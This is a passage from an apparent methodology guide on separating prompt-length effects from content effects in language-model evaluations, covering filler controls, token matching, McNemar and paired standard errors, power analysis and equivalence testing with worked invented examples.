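| Masked tokens | Same numbering, fewer visible tokens | Same | No visible block | Nothing visible | None |
| Fixed filler | Same | Same | Often a list or a row of symbols | Usually low | None about any question |
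| Filler before the question | Same | Question comes later, answer in the same place | Often a list or a row of symbols | Usually low | None about any question |
| Repeated text | Same, if cut to length | Same | Repetitive | Fluent within each copy | Nothing new, but relevant |
| Coherent irrelevant text with matched layout | Same | Same | Same | Same | None about the task, but the model may act on it |

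The first two rows are not length-matched. They measure the noise floor and the effect of harmless changes to the format.

None of the other controls in the table changes length alone. Long runs of spaces can do more harm than neutral words, and masking leaves a gap in the position numbers.

Repeated text is the least neutral filler. If the prompt contains the question twice, every token in the second copy can attend to the entire first copy, while early tokens in the first copy cannot attend to later ones. A second copy may therefore help for reasons unrelated to length. Baherwani and colleagues did not include repeated questions among their 17 fillers and name them as an extension of their work.

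Coherent irrelevant text is usually the best length control for a page of advice. *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* uses office-supply instructions because random strings might distract a model in an unrealistic way. It calls them "a control, not a harmless placebo", since unrelated instructions can still change what a model does.

Running plain filler as well divides the content effect further. If $A_I$ is the accuracy with coherent irrelevant text, then

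$$A_C - A_F = (A_C - A_I) + (A_I - A_F)$$

In the invented example from the first section, accuracy was 64.5% with filler and 70.0% with useful text. Suppose coherent but irrelevant text gives 66.0%. Then 4.0 points of the 5.5-point content effect come from replacing coherent irrelevant text with useful text, and 1.5 come from replacing filler with coherent irrelevant text.

### Matching the number of tokens

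Two texts with the same number of words can have different numbers of tokens. A hundred copies of "pause" may take 100 tokens. The first hundred Fibonacci numbers run up to 21 digits, so a tokenizer that splits digits into groups of three would use 391 tokens for them, not counting spaces. Matching these two fillers by word count would make the second nearly four times as long as the first in tokens.

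Prompts with the same number of characters can have different numbers of tokens. Xu and colleagues use four characters per token as a rough description of length but count tokens exactly for their controls. A hundred dots separated by spaces would be about 50 tokens by the rough rule, but a tokenizer that gives each dot its own token would produce at least 100.

Baherwani and colleagues instead ran a binary search over the number of words for each combination of filler and model. They counted tokens with Anthropic's token-counting service for Claude models and ran the tokenizer themselves for open models. The search works because adding words increases the token count, so each check rules out about half of the remaining word counts.

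Suppose the target is 100 tokens of Fibonacci numbers, under the same invented tokenizer, and the search starts with a range of 1 to 100 numbers:

| Numbers tried | Tokens | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 110 | Try fewer |
| 25 | 34 | Try more |
| 37 | 65 | Try more |
| 43 | 83 | Try more |
| 46 | 94 | Try more |
| 48 | 102 | Try fewer |
| 47 | 98 | Stop |

No whole number of words gives exactly 100 tokens. The experimenter can accept the two-token difference or add two short symbols, using the same two for every question.

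The final token count should cover the complete prompt, because a tokenizer may merge the last character of the filler with the first character of the next line, so counting the parts separately can give a different total. The count should also use the tokenizer of the model under test. Xu and colleagues matched the lengths of their prompts with a tokenizer for OpenAI models and then gave the same prompts to Qwen3-8B, for which the lengths may not match exactly.

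### Several fillers and several lengths

A filler effect measured with one filler may come from that filler's peculiarities. To check this, Baherwani and colleagues calculated a coefficient of variation, which divides the standard deviation of the effects across fillers by the size of their average:

$$\text{CV} = \frac{s_\Delta}{|\bar{\Delta}|}$$

A low coefficient means that the fillers have similar effects. On four-digit multiplication with ten solved examples, all 17 fillers raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy at one length. The average gain was 2.1 points with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the coefficient was about 0.2. At 100 tokens, the average gain was 0.8 points and the coefficient was 1.4. An experimenter who tested only the first length would have concluded that the choice of filler hardly mattered.

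The researchers take a low coefficient as consistent with a benefit from extra computation, but it is equally consistent with anything else the fillers share, such as a longer distance between question and answer. A high coefficient can also mislead, because dividing by an average near zero gives a very large number. With 20 examples and 100 tokens, the coefficient was 7.4 even though the fillers differed by only about one point. The researchers do not interpret that value.

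It makes sense to choose fillers that could fail in different ways, such as a row of symbols, an ordered list and a passage of irrelevant prose. One of the filler lengths has to match the useful text, because the experimenter measures the content effect at that length. A shorter and a longer version show whether the filler's effect grows with length. If accuracy collapses at one length, as it did with 2,048 spaces, the filler itself may have disrupted the model. If accuracy rises and then falls, as it did when Brauer and colleagues lengthened their filler, testing only one length could miss the gain.

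The experimenter should choose the fillers before seeing any scores and report all of them. If 17 fillers have no effect and chance moves each score by a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the highest score will be about 2.7 points too high on average. Anyone who picks that filler has to test it again on new questions.

### Refusals and unreadable answers

Filler can lower a score just by changing the form of the answers, as animal names did with Qwen3.5-397B. The score also depends on the marking program. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, raised one model's score on school mathematics problems from 23.2% to 56.6% by changing only the rule for extracting answers from identical outputs.

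For each condition, an experimenter should count the refusals, the answers the program could not parse, the replies that reached the length limit, and the replies that contained reasoning when the prompt allowed none. If these counts are similar across conditions, they can't explain much of the difference in accuracy. If they differ, someone has to read the affected replies.

*Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* includes such a check. Its author reviewed the marking program's messages for every result that changed between conditions and found that the failures came from real errors, not trivial differences in format. The extra instruction to put the task ahead of the skill, however, caused eight new failures on tasks that the models had passed both with and without the skill, and these were mostly errors of format or output discipline.

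Discarding unreadable replies can leave different questions in each condition, as it did for Opus 4.6. Dropping a question from every condition if any reply to it is unreadable keeps the questions the same, but the remaining questions may be easier than the full set. It is safer to count unreadable replies as wrong in the main analysis, then score the same replies again with a more tolerant method and report both results.

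### Comparing answers question by question

Suppose the invented experiment used the same 400 questions in every condition. The model answered 280 correctly with useful text and 258 with filler:

| | Filler correct | Filler wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful text correct | 230 | 50 | 280 |
| Useful text wrong | 28 | 92 | 120 |
| Total | 258 | 142 | 400 |

Only the 78 questions that the model answered correctly in one condition but not the other show which condition was better. It got 50 of them right with useful text and the other 28 right with filler, so the content effect is $(50-28)/400 = 0.055$, or 5.5 percentage points.

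Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error for such a comparison. The paper compares two models on the same questions, but the formula works just as well for one model with two prompts. Let $d_i$ be the score with useful text minus the score with filler on question $i$. It is 1 on 50 questions, −1 on 28 and 0 on the other 322. Then

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{\sum_i (d_i - \bar d)^2}{n-1}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{400}\cdot\frac{78 - 400 \times 0.055^2}{399}} \approx 0.0219$$

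The sum is 78 minus a small correction because each changed answer contributes a square of 1. The 95% interval is

$$5.5 \pm 1.96 \times 2.19 \approx 5.5 \pm 4.3$$

or about 1.2 to 9.8 points. The data rule out a content effect of zero, but the true effect could be one point or nearly ten.

If the experimenter had kept only the two totals, the standard error would have been

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.700 \times 0.300}{400} + \frac{0.645 \times 0.355}{400}} \approx 0.033$$

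and the interval would have run from −1.0 to 12.0 points, which includes zero. Pairing helps because a hard question tends to be hard under both prompts, and subtracting the scores removes that shared difficulty. Miller calls this a "free" gain in precision because it needs no further runs.

McNemar's test starts from the same 78 questions. If useful text and filler were equally good, each of these questions would be as likely to favour one as the other. We would expect 39 on each side, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{78}/2 \approx 4.4$. Fifty is 2.5 standard deviations above 39, and squaring that distance gives the statistic:

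$$\chi^2 = \frac{(50-28)^2}{50+28} = \frac{484}{78} \approx 6.2, \qquad p \approx 0.013$$

When few answers change, calculating the p-value exactly from the binomial distribution is safer. With the office-supply text instead of no skill, 14 results improved and 21 got worse. The formula gives a p-value of about 0.24, while the exact calculation gives 0.31, which is the value the paper reports.

Unreadable answers can change the conclusion. Suppose that on 10 of the 50 questions scored as correct only with useful text, the model also answered correctly with filler, but in a form the program could not read. The true counts would be 40 and 28, the difference would shrink to 3.0 points, and the p-value would rise to about 0.15.

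### Results that are not independent

The calculations above treat the 400 questions as independent. If the experimenter writes each question in five ways, the 2,000 results still come from only 400 questions, and the five versions of a question will tend to succeed or fail together. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models (2026)* handles this by resampling whole questions, each with all its paraphrases.

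Ignoring such groups can make results look much more precise than they are. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error. Xu and colleagues averaged results within each simulated user and then resampled users, because each user's questions share the same history.

The skill study calculates its intervals by resampling tasks, but its McNemar tests count each of the 504 combinations of task and model separately. This inconsistency makes little difference here, because intervals calculated from the 504 results would be almost the same width.

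Researchers can also test the method on comparisons with known answers. The disposition-drift paper adapts an earlier procedure that includes a null test and positive controls. The null test compares two samples from the same model, where any difference must be noise, and the positive controls are changes known to have an effect. For a length experiment, two runs of the original prompt can serve as the null test, and a hint that gives away part of the answer can serve as a positive control. An experiment that can't detect the effect of such a hint is unlikely to detect the effect of good advice.

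### How many questions and runs

In the invented example, the experimenter was somewhat lucky to get a clear result. If the true content effect is 5.5 points and the standard error is 2.19, only about 71% of experiments with 400 questions will find a significant difference. To find an effect of size $\delta$ in 80% of experiments, we need roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, \text{Var}(d)}{\delta^2}$$

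questions. With the variance in the example, about 0.19, that means about 500 questions for a 5.5-point effect and 1,700 for a 3-point effect.

Comparing the filler effect with the content effect takes more data than detecting either one. The filler effect in the example was 4.5 points. Suppose the model answered 49 questions correctly only with the filler prompt and 31 only with the original prompt. The standard error of the filler effect is then 2.23 points. The two effects differ by one point. If their errors were independent, the standard error of that difference would be 3.1 points, but the actual standard error is larger because both effects depend on the same filler score. The experimenter can say that both effects are probably above zero, but not which is larger.

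Running each question several times helps when the answers vary between runs. Miller divides the variance of a paired comparison into two parts:

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{1}{n}\left(\omega^2 + \frac{\sigma_A^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma_B^2}{K}\right)$$

Here $\omega^2$ is how much the true difference varies between questions, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of single runs under the two conditions, and $K$ is the number of runs. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, increasing the runs from one to ten lowers the smallest effect the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. More runs can't reduce $\omega^2$, so beyond some point only new questions help. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals (2025)* also finds that averaging repeated answers can make paired comparisons several times more precise.

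Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove the noise, unless the experimenter wants to study the model at that setting, because it changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variation between questions. For example, if filler raises the probability of a correct answer from 30% to 45% on a yes-or-no question, the model at temperature zero still gives the wrong answer every time. If the model begins its reply with a single-token answer, an experimenter can record the probability of that token directly.

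### Showing that filler is harmless

The other filler in the invented example scored 58.0%, two points below the original prompt. Suppose the model answered 36 questions correctly only with that filler and 44 only with the original prompt. McNemar's statistic is 0.8 and the p-value is about 0.37, so the difference is not significant.

This result does not show that the added length was harmless. The 95% interval runs from −6.4 to 2.4 points, so the loss could be larger than the whole content effect. An experiment with 20 questions would almost never find a significant loss unless the loss was very large.

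An equivalence test requires evidence that the effect is small. Before the experiment, the researcher sets a margin $m$, the largest effect that would be too small to matter. Two one-sided tests then try to reject both of these possibilities about the true effect $\Delta$:

$$H_1: \Delta \le -m \qquad\qquad H_2: \Delta \ge m$$

If the data reject both at the 5% level, the researcher can conclude that the effect lies within the margin. This is the same as checking that the 90% interval fits between $-m$ and $m$. (It is 90% because each test leaves 5% on its own side.)

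In the example, the 90% interval runs from −5.7 to 1.7 points. With a margin of 3 points, the filler fails the test because the interval extends below −3. The experiment does not show whether the filler is harmful or harmless.

Singh applies equivalence tests to compressed models, which developers often describe as equal to the originals. None of the 16 such claims that Singh assessed stated a numerical margin in advance. For planning, Singh gives the number of questions as

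$$n = \left(\frac{(1.645 + 0.842)\sqrt{p_d}}{m}\right)^2$$

where $p_d$ is the share of questions on which exactly one of the two conditions is right. The formula assumes that the true difference is zero. With $p_d = 0.20$, as in the example, and a margin of 3 points, it gives 1,374 questions.

This gives about a 60% chance of passing, not the 80% Singh states, because random error in either direction can make the test fail and the formula allows for only one direction. Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 gives the intended 80% and raises the requirement to about 1,900 questions. A margin of 1 point would need nine times as many.

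The number of questions an experiment needs depends on the share of answers that change, and a harder test doesn't necessarily need more questions. In Singh's data on compressed models, the typical share of changed results was 14.0% on MMLU and 4.8% on the harder GPQA, so MMLU needed nearly three times as many questions. Filler may change more or fewer answers than compression does, so an experimenter should estimate the share from a small trial run.

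The choice of equivalence margin needs to be justified. *Response drift across frontier large language models (2026)* used a margin of 5 points to test whether eight models were equivalent, because the gap between that group and the next was 30 to 48 points. It also reported results for margins of 3 and 7. A 5-point margin would be far too wide for the invented experiment, where the effect of interest is 5.5 points, because length could still account for most of that effect if the test were passed.

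*The Deterministic Horizon (2026)* used a 5-point equivalence margin, which was as large as the smallest effect it was trying to rule out. The paper acknowledges that passing the test was therefore compatible with an effect of that size. It had answers to 5,000 problems in each condition but no record of which answers belonged to the same problem, which made McNemar's test impossible. The equivalence test therefore used only three paired runs, and the paper calls its result suggestive. Saving a question number with every answer would have allowed a much stronger test without running the model again.
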